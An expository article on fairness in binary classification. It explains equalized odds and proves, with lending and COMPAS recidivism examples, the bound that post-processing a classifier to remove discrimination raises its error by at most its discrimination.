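# Learning non-discriminatory predictors: why removing discrimination from a classifier adds at most its discrimination to its error

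## What it means for a classifier to discriminate, and what the bound says

A binary classifier is a rule that takes recorded facts about a case and returns a yes-or-no prediction. Lenders use such rules to predict who will repay a loan, and similar rules are used in policing and criminal sentencing. A classifier can be right most of the time and still make more mistakes about one group of people than about another. One remedy is post-processing, which adjusts the trained classifier's outputs, without changing the classifier itself, so that mistakes occur at the same rates in every group. This usually lowers accuracy. A 2017 result shows that the error of the best adjusted classifier exceeds the error of the original by no more than the amount by which the original discriminated. What this bound means depends on how one measures discrimination.

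### A lender's predictions

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a lender that wants to know whether an applicant will repay a loan. The label Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The lender cannot see Y when it decides, but it sees the features X, which might cover financial, driving and housing history, education, languages spoken and household size. The protected attribute A records the group membership, such as sex or race, on which the predictions must not discriminate. The classifier, called the base predictor h, predicts 1 or 0 for each applicant, and we can suppose that the lender approves exactly the applicants who get a 1.

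Real lenders work much like this. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US platform where software alone approves and prices them. To comply with fair lending law, models of this kind leave out race and sex, but other features can stand in for them. Many features, each only slightly correlated with a group, can together identify its members with high accuracy, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning.

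Error is the probability that the prediction differs from the label, P(h ≠ Y). It is also called the expected 0-1 loss, since a wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0. The bound applies to this error, which treats refusing someone who would have repaid as exactly as bad as lending to someone who defaults. Lenders generally don't weigh the two mistakes equally. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, assumed in a case study of credit scores that a bad loan costs 82/18 times as much as a mistaken refusal, or about four and a half times.

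A single error figure hides which mistakes occur and who suffers them. Two rates recover that information. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives (here, people who would repay) whom the classifier predicts positive. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives (people who would default) whom it predicts positive. Both have a value in each group a:

True positive rate in group a = P(h = 1 | Y = 1, A = a)

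False positive rate in group a = P(h = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

### Equalized odds and its rivals

Hardt and colleagues proposed a criterion called equalized odds, which requires both rates to be the same in every group. Under it, once we know whether a person would repay, the prediction gives no further information about that person's group. They also proposed a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only the true positive rate to be the same in every group. In lending, this protects people who would repay but puts no condition on how many defaulters from each group get loans. In their case study of 301,536 credit scores from 2003, the common practice of using a single cutoff for all races violated both criteria, because Black people who did not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who did not default.

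A lender can meet either requirement while approving different shares of the two groups. Suppose that h approves 80% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would not, in both groups, so that equalized odds holds. If 70% of one group would repay and 50% of the other, the approval rates are 59% and 45%, and the gap is due entirely to the difference in repayment. Repayment rates did differ in the loans that Coots and colleagues audited, where Black borrowers and men had higher default rates than other groups.

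Demographic parity, an earlier criterion, would forbid this outcome because it requires the same approval rate in every group, whatever the labels. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender can satisfy it by choosing qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in another, as long as the percentages match. They also object that it can rule out a perfect predictor. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, since its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group. But in the case above it violates demographic parity, because it approves exactly the people who would repay, who make up 70% of one group and 50% of the other. If those two groups are the same size, any classifier that satisfies demographic parity must be wrong about at least 10% of applicants.

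When repayment rates differ between groups and no classifier is perfect, the most accurate one will generally have different error rates in each group, as *Classification* points out. Enforcing equalized odds then makes the predictions for some groups worse than they could be. The textbook answers that unequal rates show who bears the burden of the classifier's mistakes, and that reporting them gives the lender a reason to collect better data and build a better model. This seems to me a good argument for measuring the rates, but whether it is also a good argument for equalizing them depends partly on how much accuracy this loses, which the bound limits.

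### Measuring discrimination

A classifier that somebody has trained for accuracy alone will rarely satisfy equalized odds exactly, so we need a measure of how far it misses. Woodworth and colleagues take the gap between the two groups in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates, and use the larger of the two. With TPR and FPR for the two rates and a subscript for the group, the discrimination of h is

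disc(h) = max( |TPR₀ − TPR₁| , |FPR₀ − FPR₁| ).

A classifier's discrimination ranges from 0, when equalized odds holds, to 1. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a software toolkit for checking models, describes the same measure as the "equalized odds difference".

Each rate in the formula is a share of the people in a particular group with a particular label. Suppose that people from a small group who would repay make up 1% of all applicants, and that the lender rejects all of them but approves 80% of the people in the other group who would repay. The gap in true positive rates between the groups is then 0.8. Measured as a share of all applicants, this mistreatment could never exceed 0.01, and a test that tolerates discrepancies of up to 0.1 would miss it. Woodworth and colleagues say they chose their definition because a predictor could otherwise be arbitrarily unfair to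 a small group with almost no measured discrimination. They add that their definition encourages lenders to collect enough data about minority groups.

Which outcome counts as "positive" is a convention, and studies of credit often reverse the one used here. In *Beyond Aggregate Calibration*, Boddupalli (2026) analysed 1,344,936 loans from the platform LendingClub with default as the positive outcome, and compared borrowers by income, not by race or sex. The model correctly identified 72.84% of the defaulters who earned less than $50,000 but only 55.98% of those who earned more than $100,000, a gap of 16.86 percentage points in true positive rates. If we count repayment as positive instead, a defaulter whom the model misses becomes a false positive, so the same gap appears in the false positive rates. The switch swaps the gaps in true and false positive rates, which leaves discrimination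 unchanged because it is the larger of the two, but changes equal opportunity because it depends only on the gap in true positive rates.

Despite its name, this measure of discrimination does not establish that a classifier is unfair, because it depends only on the joint statistics of prediction, label and group. Hardt and colleagues constructed two hypothetical situations that have identical joint statistics but look very different morally. In one, the most accurate score shifts people up or down according to their group itself, which resembles profiling. In the other, the most accurate score uses only a feature such as wealth, which directly predicts repayment and happens to be correlated with the group. No test that looks only at the score, the label and the group can tell the two apart. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation of equalized odds as a reason to investigate further,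 not as proof of unfairness, and they don't treat satisfying equalized odds as proof of fairness either.

Other definitions of discrimination can lead to different conclusions about the same industry. Coots and colleagues tested whether loans to different groups were equally profitable, on the theory that a lender who prices risk correctly should earn about the same from each. The annualized return was 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, which suggests that the platform's pricing favoured Black borrowers. Their test concerns prices given risk, while equalized odds concerns approvals given the eventual outcome, so a lender could do well on either test and badly on the other.

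### The bound on an example

Suppose a lender has two groups of applicants and uses the base predictor below. Half of each group would repay, so the labels are balanced in both groups.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants | 70% | 30% |
| Share who would repay | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| True positive rate | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Error within the group | 0.15 | 0.25 |
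| Approval rate | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In group 0, the lender wrongly approves 10% of the people who would default and wrongly refuses 20% of those who would repay. Half the group would default and half would repay, so the error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The same calculation for group 1 gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. Weighted by group size, the base predictor's error is 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.18. The true positive rates and the false positive rates each differ by 0.1 between the groups, so the discrimination is 0.1.

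A person who would repay has a 30% chance of refusal in group 1 and a 20% chance in group 0. A lender who checked only approval rates would miss this difference, because the rates are identical and demographic parity holds exactly.

The bound is Lemma 4 of *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), which appeared in the proceedings of that year's Conference on Learning Theory (COLT). It concerns derived predictors, that is, corrections that see only the base predictor's output and the person's group, and that may also use chance. Among the derived predictors that satisfy equalized odds exactly, call the one with the lowest error h*, the optimal derived predictor. Then

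error(h*) ≤ error(h) + disc(h).

Removing all discrimination from a classifier increases its error by at most the amount of discrimination removed. Woodworth and colleagues state the lemma using a tolerance α. If h has discrimination of at most α, then h* has no discrimination and its error is at most α higher than that of h. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) restates the lemma as the sum above. The lemma holds however h was trained and whatever features it uses. But it refers to the true population rates, which a lender with a finite set of past loans can only estimate.

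For the lender in the example, the right-hand side is 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.28. Out of 10,000 applicants, the base predictor misclassifies 1,800, and some correction satisfies equalized odds while misclassifying at most 2,800. This guarantee matters because a predictor can satisfy equalized odds and still be useless. A lender who approves everybody satisfies it, since the true and false positive rates are 1 in both groups, but misclassifies 5,000 applicants.

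The best correction has an error of at most 0.28. This bound depends only on the base predictor's error and discrimination. Lenders with the same values for both can still differ in the sizes of their groups, in how many people repay, and in whether one rate or both differ between groups. The bound has to hold for all of these lenders, so the best correction for a particular lender may well have a lower error.

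## How a corrected predictor is derived from an existing one

The best correction for the lender in the example has an error of 0.25, below the upper bound of 0.28. Hardt and colleagues showed how to find it. They wanted a correction that a lender could add after training, because changing a complicated training process tends to complicate it further. To build the correction, the lender needs eight counts from past data, one for each combination of base output, group and true label.

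### Four probabilities

The two groups and the base predictor's two possible outputs divide applicants into four kinds. A derived predictor can only set one fixed approval probability for each kind, so four numbers describe it completely. Let kₐ be the probability that the lender keeps an approval in group a, and rₐ the probability that it reverses a refusal there. Setting both k's to 1 and both r's to 0 gives back the base predictor.

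Suppose that the base predictor has a false positive rate of f and a true positive rate of t in some group. It approves a share f of the group's defaulters, and the lender keeps a fraction k of those approvals. It refuses the other 1 − f, and the lender reverses a fraction r of those refusals. The same reasoning applies to the people who would repay, so the corrected rates are

new false positive rate = k·f + r·(1 − f)

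new true positive rate = k·t + r·(1 − t).

The same k and r appear in both lines because the lender cannot tell, when it decides, which applicants would repay. It therefore cannot withdraw only its bad approvals or reverse only its bad refusals. Any change it makes to approved or refused applicants affects repayers and defaulters in that group at the same rate.

### The points each group can reach

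We can plot each group as a point, with its false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis. A perfect predictor is at the top left, (0, 1). On the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two rates are equal, so approval is independent of repayment within the group. Four simple rules give the following points for the lender.

| Rule within the group | k | r | Group 0 | Group 1 |
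|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Follow the base predictor | 1 | 0 | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.7) |
| Do the opposite | 0 | 1 | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.3) |
| Approve everyone | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Each group's four points are the corners of a parallelogram. The new rates are linear in k and r, so as k and r range from 0 to 1, the group's point covers exactly this parallelogram. Hardt and colleagues proved that a derived predictor can achieve a given set of rates exactly when each group's point lies in that group's parallelogram. In *Lecture 13*, notes for a statistics course, Chen (2021) adds that each point in the parallelogram corresponds to only one choice of k and r if f and t differ. If f and t are equal, all four corners lie on the diagonal and the parallelogram flattens into a line.

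Under equalized odds, both groups must be at the same point, and that point must lie in both parallelograms. Each group beyond the second adds only two probabilities and another parallelogram that must contain the point.

### Finding the best common point

When the groups share a point (x, y), the error is P(Y = 0)·x + P(Y = 1)·(1 − y), a formula that doesn't include the sizes of the groups. Group 1 would restrict the choice of point just as much if it made up 1% of the lender's applicants instead of 30%.

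In the example, the base predictor does better in group 0 on both rates, and group 1's parallelogram lies inside group 0's, so the overlap is group 1's parallelogram. Half of all applicants would repay, so the error is smallest where y − x is largest. The error is linear in x and y, so its minimum over the parallelogram is at one of the four corners. The value of y − x is 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), −0.5 at (0.8, 0.3) and 0.5 at (0.2, 0.7). The best common point is therefore (0.2, 0.7), with an error of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25.

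This is already group 1's point, so the lender leaves group 1 alone. It has to move group 0 from (0.1, 0.8) to (0.2, 0.7), and the formulas for the new rates give two equations:

0.1k₀ + 0.9r₀ = 0.2

0.8k₀ + 0.2r₀ = 0.7

The solution is k₀ = 59/70 and r₀ = 9/70. In group 0, the corrected predictor keeps each of the base predictor's approvals with a probability of about 84% and changes each refusal to an approval with a probability of about 13%. Out of 10,000 applicants, 7,000 belong to group 0, and on average the correction affects them as follows.

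| Group 0 | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the base predictor | 2,800 | 350 | 3,150 |
| Approvals withdrawn | 440 | 55 | 495 |
| Refusals reversed | 90 | 405 | 495 |
| Approved after the correction | 2,450 | 700 | 3,150 |

The lender approves as many people in group 0 as before, but 350 of the approvals now go to people who would default instead of people who would repay. Each of these changes adds two mistakes, a wrong refusal and a wrong approval, so total mistakes across both groups rise by 700, from 1,800 to 2,500.

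A computer can find the answer without any geometry, because the problem is a linear program: it minimizes a linear function of several variables subject to linear constraints. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, write the program out in full. With the lender's numbers, the task is to choose four probabilities between 0 and 1 that minimize

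0.5 − 0.245k₀ + 0.245r₀ − 0.075k₁ + 0.075r₁

subject to

0.1k₀ + 0.9r₀ = 0.2k₁ + 0.8r₁ (equal false positive rates)

0.8k₀ + 0.2r₀ = 0.7k₁ + 0.3r₁ (equal true positive rates).

The 0.5 is the error of refusing everyone. The coefficient for each kind of applicant is the share of all applicants who are of that kind and would default, minus the share who are of that kind and would repay. For example, people in group 0 whom the base predictor approves and who would default make up 3.5% of all applicants, and those it approves who would repay make up 28%, so the coefficient is 0.035 − 0.28 = −0.245.

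The program can have more than one solution. Awasthi and colleagues note that when half of all people are positives, as here, adding the same constant to all four probabilities leaves the error unchanged. The lender cannot do this, because k₁ is already 1 and r₁ is already 0, so any constant would push one of them outside the range from 0 to 1.

The best point also depends on how many people would repay. Suppose the rates in both groups stayed the same but only 10% of applicants would repay. The point (0.2, 0.7) would then have an error of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.21, while refusing everyone would have an error of 0.10. The optimal derived predictor would refuse everyone, which is no use to a lender.

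Equal opportunity drops the requirement of equal false positive rates, so only the true positive rates must match. The best correction for the example then leaves the lender's decisions about group 0 unchanged and approves a third of the people in group 1 whom the base predictor refuses. This raises group 1's true positive rate from 0.7 to 0.8, matching group 0, and its false positive rate from 0.2 to about 0.47. The error is 0.205, compared with 0.18 for the base predictor and 0.25 under equalized odds, where the best correction changes decisions about group 0 instead.

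All of this assumes that the past data record each person's group correctly. Awasthi and colleagues studied what happens when some of those records are wrong but the lender knows the true group of each new applicant. They proved that the correction cannot widen either gap between the groups if two conditions hold. Among people with the same label and the same true group, mistakes in the records must be independent of the base predictor's output. For each label, the rates of mistaken records in the two groups must both be below 1 and add up to at most 1. A moderate violation of the first condition, or a minimal violation of the second, can leave the corrected predictor more discriminatory than the original.

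### Why the correction needs chance

Without randomization, every k and r must be 0 or 1, so each group can reach only the corners of its parallelogram. In the example, the groups share only the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). A lender that does not randomize can satisfy equalized odds only by refusing everyone or approving everyone, which gives an error of 0.5, compared with 0.25 with randomization.

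When accuracy is the only aim, no randomized classifier can beat the deterministic one that predicts 1 wherever a positive label is at least as likely as a negative one. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) shows that a fairness constraint can change this. In its example for demographic parity, everyone in one group has identical features, so a deterministic classifier must approve all of that group or none of it. Demographic parity then requires it to do the same to the other group, and its error is 1/2 either way. A randomized classifier can instead approve a random half of the first group and the clearly better qualified half of the second, which also satisfies demographic parity and has an error of only 3/8. The paper covers criteria that equalize a single rate, whereas equalized odds requires matching two rates at once,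 which is harder to do without randomization.

A lender who wants to avoid randomizing can go back to the features X, which allow many more deterministic rules than the base predictor's output does, but a rule chosen for its accuracy will rarely satisfy equalized odds. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, give two conditions that a deterministic rule must meet to do so. Both predictions must occur in every group, and among people with the same label, the features that lead to a given prediction must be equally common in every group. The first condition rules out constant classifiers, which satisfy equalized odds trivially, so the theorem should be read as covering only non-constant ones. The second nearly restates equalized odds, but it shows why the criterion is hard to meet. The rule must select equal shares of two different populations among the positives, and again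 among the negatives.

Tang and Zhang use a single yes-or-no feature to illustrate the difficulty of satisfying equalized odds without randomizing predictions. Predicting 1 when the feature is present gives false and true positive rates of (0.4, 0.6) in one group and (0.7, 0.2) in the other. Predicting 1 when it is absent gives (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.8). Neither pair of rates in the first group matches a pair in the second, so only constant classifiers satisfy equalized odds without randomization. Randomizing lets both groups reach (0.4, 0.6), which has an accuracy of 60%. A constant classifier has an accuracy of 50%, because half of all labels in this example are positive.

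They also compared two published training methods on samples of 500 people drawn from this distribution. The methods had similar accuracy, 55% for the deterministic one and 54% for the randomized one, but the deterministic classifier had a discrimination of 0.34 on average, compared with 0.03 for the randomized one.

The example depends on the feature having only two values. If X includes a detail that varies finely, such as the exact millisecond at which an application arrived, a deterministic rule can use that detail in place of a coin flip and achieve what a randomized rule achieves, though its decisions would still effectively depend on chance.

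For randomized classifiers, Tang and Zhang proved that if the base predictor is non-trivial, some non-trivial derived predictor satisfies equalized odds. They assume that the base predictor's true and false positive rates differ by at least some fixed amount in every group. Each parallelogram then has some width on both sides of the diagonal, and since all of them contain the diagonal, they also overlap away from it.

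The requirement "in every group" is stronger than the theorem's wording suggests. A predictor that approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other can be right most of the time if repayment rates differ enough, but it does not distinguish repayers from defaulters within either group. Both parallelograms then collapse onto the diagonal, and every correction that satisfies equalized odds approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate. Woodworth and colleagues use a predictor of this kind to show how badly post-processing can fail.

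### Correcting a score

A yes-or-no decision is often based on a score, which is higher for people who are more likely to repay. The score contains information that the decision discards, so correcting the score can give a lower error than correcting the decision, sometimes a much lower one. As the lender lowers its cutoff from the highest score to the lowest, each group's point moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) along its own curve, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

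The obvious correction is to give each group its own cutoff. This is enough for equal opportunity if the curves are continuous, because the lender can pick any true positive rate and find a cutoff in each group that produces it. Separate cutoffs achieve equalized odds only where the curves cross. The curves may cross only at the two ends, and a crossing in between may be a poor compromise between false positives and false negatives.

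Hardt and colleagues solve this by having the lender pick at random between two cutoffs for each applicant in a group. The group's point is then the weighted average of the two cutoffs' points. For example, if a strict cutoff gives (0.05, 0.5) and a lenient one gives (0.25, 0.9), using each half the time gives (0.15, 0.7). People above both cutoffs always get the loan, people below both never do, and those in between get it with a probability of one half. Mixing cutoffs lets a group reach any point between its curve and the diagonal, as well as points above the curve where it dips inward. If the base predictor outputs only yes or no, the curve has a single bend, at (f, t).

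The common point must again be one that every group can reach. At any given false positive rate, the highest true positive rate that all groups can reach is the lowest value among their curves, after mixtures have made each curve concave. The best corrected predictor lies somewhere on this pointwise minimum, so the group for which the score works worst at each false positive rate limits the true positive rate for everyone. The credit scores that Hardt and colleagues studied were more accurate for white people than for any of the minority groups.

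To choose a point on the minimum, the lender weights the two kinds of mistake by their costs and by how common the two labels are. Hardt and colleagues' formula for this step omits the label frequencies, so taken literally it gives the expected cost only when the labels are balanced. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) includes them.

The rates alone do not determine which applicants get a randomized decision, because many pairs of cutoffs can produce the same rates. Hardt and colleagues chose the pair with the fewest people in between. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) works through the results on the same credit data, with rescaled scores. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both had a 50% chance of a loan, although the first was 6.6 times more likely to default. At a score of 24.5, the chance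 was zero. Black applicants between their own two cutoffs had a 97.2% chance. Small and colleagues replace the fixed chance between cutoffs with one that rises smoothly with the score. Equalized odds constrains only the average chance of approval among a group's repayers and the average among its defaulters, so the smooth version can keep the same group rates.

A lender that objects to random decisions can sometimes avoid them by accepting a little discrimination. Cruz and Hardt point out that exact equality can force every group but one to randomize, because the common point may lie on only one group's curve. They let the groups' points differ by up to a chosen slack in each rate, which caps the discrimination at that level, and find the best solution with a linear program. In one of their examples, a slack of 0.05 let every group's point lie on the edge of its own region, and the solution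 no longer needed random decisions.

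## Why the added error is at most the discrimination

For any particular lender, the linear program gives the exact error of the best correction. A bound that holds for every lender needs a different argument, because the best common point differs from lender to lender. Woodworth and colleagues pick a cruder point that is easy to describe, show that both groups can reach it, and bound its error. The best correction has no more error than this point, so the bound applies to it too.

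### The exact statement

Woodworth and colleagues write Q(L, α) for the set of binary predictors whose error is at most L and whose discrimination is at most α. In this notation, Lemma 4 is

if h is in Q(error(h), α), then h* is in Q(error(h) + α, 0).

h* is again the optimal derived predictor. Setting α to disc(h), the smallest value that meets the condition, gives the earlier form of the bound. The notation is a little loose because the paper defines Q for predictors that use only X, while h* also uses the group and randomness, but this doesn't affect the proof.

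### A common target

Let f₀ and f₁ be the base predictor's false positive rates in the two groups, and t₀ and t₁ its true positive rates. The proof takes the worse value of each:

f = the higher of f₀ and f₁

t = the lower of t₀ and t₁.

The point (f, t) is the target for both groups, and equalized odds holds if both can reach it. In the lending example, the target is (0.2, 0.7), which is group 1's own point.

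The proof uses only half of each group's parallelogram, the triangle with corners at (fₐ, tₐ), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The lender can put the group anywhere in this triangle by choosing at random, for each applicant, whether to follow the base predictor, approve regardless or refuse regardless.

Now suppose that f ≤ t, as in the example. Let w be the probability of following the base predictor, u the probability of approving regardless and v the probability of refusing regardless. The weights that put group a at the target are

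w = (t − f) / (tₐ − fₐ)

u = f − w·fₐ

v = 1 − w − u.

When the lender approves or refuses people regardless of the base predictor's output, it treats repayers and defaulters alike. Any difference between the group's two corrected rates must therefore come from the applicants for whom the lender follows the base predictor, so that difference determines w. Then u makes up the rest of the false positive rate.

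These weights are valid probabilities because fₐ ≤ f ≤ t ≤ tₐ. The target's two rates are no further apart than the group's, so w lies between 0 and 1. Since f is at least fₐ, u cannot be negative. Rearranging the last formula gives v = (1 − t) − w(1 − tₐ), which cannot be negative either, since 1 − t is at least 1 − tₐ. If tₐ and fₐ are equal, the formula for w fails, but then all four numbers are equal and the group is already at the target.

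For group 0 in the example, w = 5/7, u = 9/70 and v = 11/70. The lender therefore keeps approvals with probability w + u = 59/70 and reverses refusals with probability u = 9/70, the same values as before.

### The cost of moving to the target

The target's false positive rate is the higher of the two groups' rates, so one group's rate doesn't change and the other's rises by the gap between them. The target's true positive rate is the lower of the two groups' rates, so one group keeps its rate and the other's falls by the gap. Discrimination, disc(h), is the larger of these two gaps, so no rate in either group gets worse by more than disc(h).

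The remaining step turns these four changes into a change in overall error. Let D₀ and D₁ be the shares of all applicants who belong to each group and would default, and R₀ and R₁ the shares who belong to each group and would repay. The base predictor's error is

error(h) = D₀f₀ + D₁f₁ + R₀(1 − t₀) + R₁(1 − t₁).

Moving to the target replaces f₀ and f₁ with f, and t₀ and t₁ with t. The error therefore rises by

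D₀(f − f₀) + D₁(f − f₁) + R₀(t₀ − t) + R₁(t₁ − t).

Each bracket is at most disc(h), and the four shares add up to 1, so the sum is at most disc(h). In the example, the sum is as follows.

| Applicants | Share of all applicants | Mistake rate before | Mistake rate at the target | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, would default | 35% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.035 |
| Group 0, would repay | 35% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.035 |
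| Group 1, would default | 15% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Group 1, would repay | 15% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The error rises by 0.07, from 0.18 to 0.25. The proof gives an upper bound of 0.28 because it allows for a rise of 0.1 in every row, including the two for group 1, where nothing changes. Counting only the actual changes gives tighter versions of the bound.

The bound uses the larger gap rather than the sum of the two because only one gap can affect the chance of a mistake about a given applicant. In the example, the true positive rates and the false positive rates both differ by 0.1, but the first difference matters only for applicants who would repay and the second only for those who would default.

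The target is one of the points that the optimal derived predictor could have used, and by definition that predictor has the lowest error of them all. Putting the steps together gives

error(h*) ≤ error at the target ≤ error(h) + disc(h).

In the lending example, the target is already the best common point, so all of the slack comes from the second inequality.

### An assumption the proof does not need

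The published proof assumes, "without loss of generality", that the true positive rate is at least 0.5 and the false positive rate at most 0.5 in every group. Woodworth and colleagues explain this as requiring the predictor to be "at least as good as chance". The proof uses this assumption only to guarantee that f ≤ 0.5 ≤ t, which puts the target inside both triangles.

But the assumption does lose generality. A cautious lender might approve 40% of the people in a group who would repay and 5% of those who would default. This is much better than chance, since repayers are eight times as likely to get a loan, but the true positive rate is below 0.5. Counting default as the positive outcome changes the false and true positive rates from (0.05, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.95), reversing every decision changes them to (0.95, 0.6), and doing both gives (0.4, 0.05). None of these pairs meets the assumption,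 and reversing the decisions would also change the base predictor whose error the lemma is about.

Real predictors can come close to violating this assumption. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examined a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, using records from Broward County, Florida. It treated medium and high scores as positive predictions and checked them against two years of later arrests. Among white defendants, the score flagged 505 of the 966 who reoffended, a true positive rate of 52.3%. Among black defendants, it flagged 805 of the 1,795 who did not reoffend, a false positive rate of 44.8%. A slightly stricter cutoff that missed 23 more white reoffenders would have violated the assumption.

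The argument for reaching the target used only f ≤ t, a much weaker condition. If the cautious lender's rates are (0.05, 0.4) in one group and (0.1, 0.3) in the other, the target is (0.1, 0.3), and the weights above still work.

The remaining case is when f is greater than t. This always happens if the base predictor is worse than chance in some group, but it can also happen when the predictor is better than chance in both. Awasthi and colleagues assume in part of their analysis that the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate in every group, which they describe as "kind of a minimal requirement" for a useful predictor. Rates of (0.02, 0.2) in group 0 and (0.3, 0.6) in group 1 satisfy this, but the target is (0.3, 0.2), which is below the diagonal. Group 0 cannot reach it, because at a false positive rate of 0.3 its lowest achievable true positive rate is about 0.245.

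No lender would want to reach this target anyway. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) points out that a classifier below the chance diagonal has higher false positive and false negative rates than some classifier that ignores its input. Here, approving a random 25% of all applicants gives a false positive rate of 0.25, lower than the target's 0.3, and a true positive rate of 0.25, higher than the target's 0.2.

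A short calculation, which can be added to the published proof, shows that the bound survives. Let q be the share of all applicants who would repay. Since f is greater than t,

error at the target = (1 − q)·f + q·(1 − t) ≥ (1 − q)·f + q·(1 − f).

The expression on the right is the error of approving every applicant with probability f. It is a weighted average of 1 − q, the error of approving everyone, and q, the error of refusing everyone. An average cannot be lower than both of the numbers that go into it, so one of these two constant predictions has an error no greater than the target's. As Hardt and colleagues note, constant predictions always satisfy equalized odds, and the lender can derive them from any base predictor by ignoring its output. Therefore

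error(h*) ≤ the lower of q and 1 − q ≤ error at the target ≤ error(h) + disc(h).

The last inequality still holds because the calculation of the target's error does not depend on whether the target can be reached. The lemma is therefore true for every binary base predictor, however bad.

If the groups in this example are the same size and half of each would repay, the base predictor has an error of 0.38 and a discrimination of 0.4, so the bound is 0.78. The error is 0.55 for the unreachable target, 0.5 for the constant predictions, and about 0.42 for the best correction.

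### When the best correction beats the target

In the lending example, group 1 has the worse value of both rates. The target is cruder when each group is worse on a different rate. For example, two groups of equal size, each with half its people who would repay, might have rates of (0.1, 0.7) in group 0 and (0.2, 0.8) in group 1. The lender is stricter with group 0, but the error is 0.20 in both groups. The discrimination is 0.1, so the bound is 0.30.

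The target takes its false positive rate from group 1 and its true positive rate from group 0, which gives (0.2, 0.7) and an error of 0.25. This target gives up accuracy unnecessarily. To move group 0 there, the lender has to raise the group's false positive rate from 0.1 to 0.2 while keeping its true positive rate at 0.7. But if the lender approves a random selection of the people in group 0 whom the base predictor refuses, both rates rise, because some of those people would repay. When the false positive rate reaches 0.2, the true positive rate is about 0.733, and the lender can only bring it back to 0.7 by also withdrawing some approvals.

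The best common point avoids this. The labels are balanced, so the lender again wants the common point (x, y) with the largest y − x. Each group's parallelogram limits how high y can be:

group 0: y ≤ 2/3 + x/3

group 1: y ≤ 4x.

The first limit is the line from group 0's point to (1, 1), and the second is the line from (0, 0) through group 1's point. Together they limit y − x to at most 2/3 − 2x/3 and at most 3x. As x rises, the first bound falls and the second rises, so the best choice is where they are equal, at x = 2/11. The point is (2/11, 8/11), or about (0.182, 0.727), which is better than the target on both rates. Its error is 5/22, or about 0.227.

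To correct the predictor, the lender keeps every approval in group 0 and reverses one refusal in 11. In group 1, it keeps every refusal and withdraws one approval in 11. Out of 10,000 applicants, the base predictor makes 2,000 mistakes, the best correction about 2,273 and the target 2,500, while the bound is 3,000.

The same pattern appears in ProPublica's data, where the score had a higher false positive rate for black defendants and a lower true positive rate for white defendants. The table compares the two cases, treating ProPublica's counts for the 6,150 black and white defendants as if they gave exact population rates.

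| | Two equal groups | Black and white defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base error | 0.200 | 0.349 |
| Discrimination | 0.100 | 0.214 |
| Error of the best correction | 0.227 | 0.384 |
| Error at the target | 0.250 | 0.462 |
| Bound | 0.300 | 0.563 |

For the defendants, the best common point is about (0.383, 0.616). To reach it, the corrected predictor would remove the flag from about 15% of the black defendants whom the score flagged and add one to about 19% of the white defendants whom it did not. This raises the error by about 0.035, while the upper bound on the increase is 0.214. Predicting that nobody will reoffend ignores the score and has an error of 0.466, and the corrected predictor is barely better. Adding 0.214 to the original error gives a limit higher than the error of either.

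## When the bound is tight, when it is loose, and how far it extends

The last step of the proof replaces the actual change in each rate with the full discrimination. Stopping before that step gives a sharper bound, which also shows when the original bound is close to the actual increase in error.

### The sharper bound

With two groups, moving to the target worsens only the lower of the two false positive rates and the higher of the two true positive rates. Therefore

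excess error ≤ D × (gap in false positive rates) + R × (gap in true positive rates).

D is the share of all applicants who would default and belong to the group with the better false positive rate. R is the share of all applicants who would repay and belong to the group with the better true positive rate. Woodworth and colleagues do not state this version, but it appears in their proof just before they replace both gaps with α. D and R cover different applicants, so they add up to at most 1, and the sharper bound never exceeds the discrimination. The sharper bound holds for every base predictor, because the best correction never has a higher error than the target, even when the groups cannot reach the target.

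In the lending example, group 0 is better on both rates, and D and R are both 35%. The sharper bound is 0.35 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.07, which equals the increase in error. For ProPublica's defendants, the bound is 0.113, about half the discrimination but still three times the actual increase in error.

If one group is worse on both rates, as in the lending example, and its true positive rate is at least its false positive rate, then its parallelogram lies inside the other group's, and the target is a corner of the inner parallelogram. The sharper bound is then exact unless refusing everyone or approving everyone has a lower error than the target. If each group is worse on a different rate, as with the defendants, the sharper bound is usually too high.

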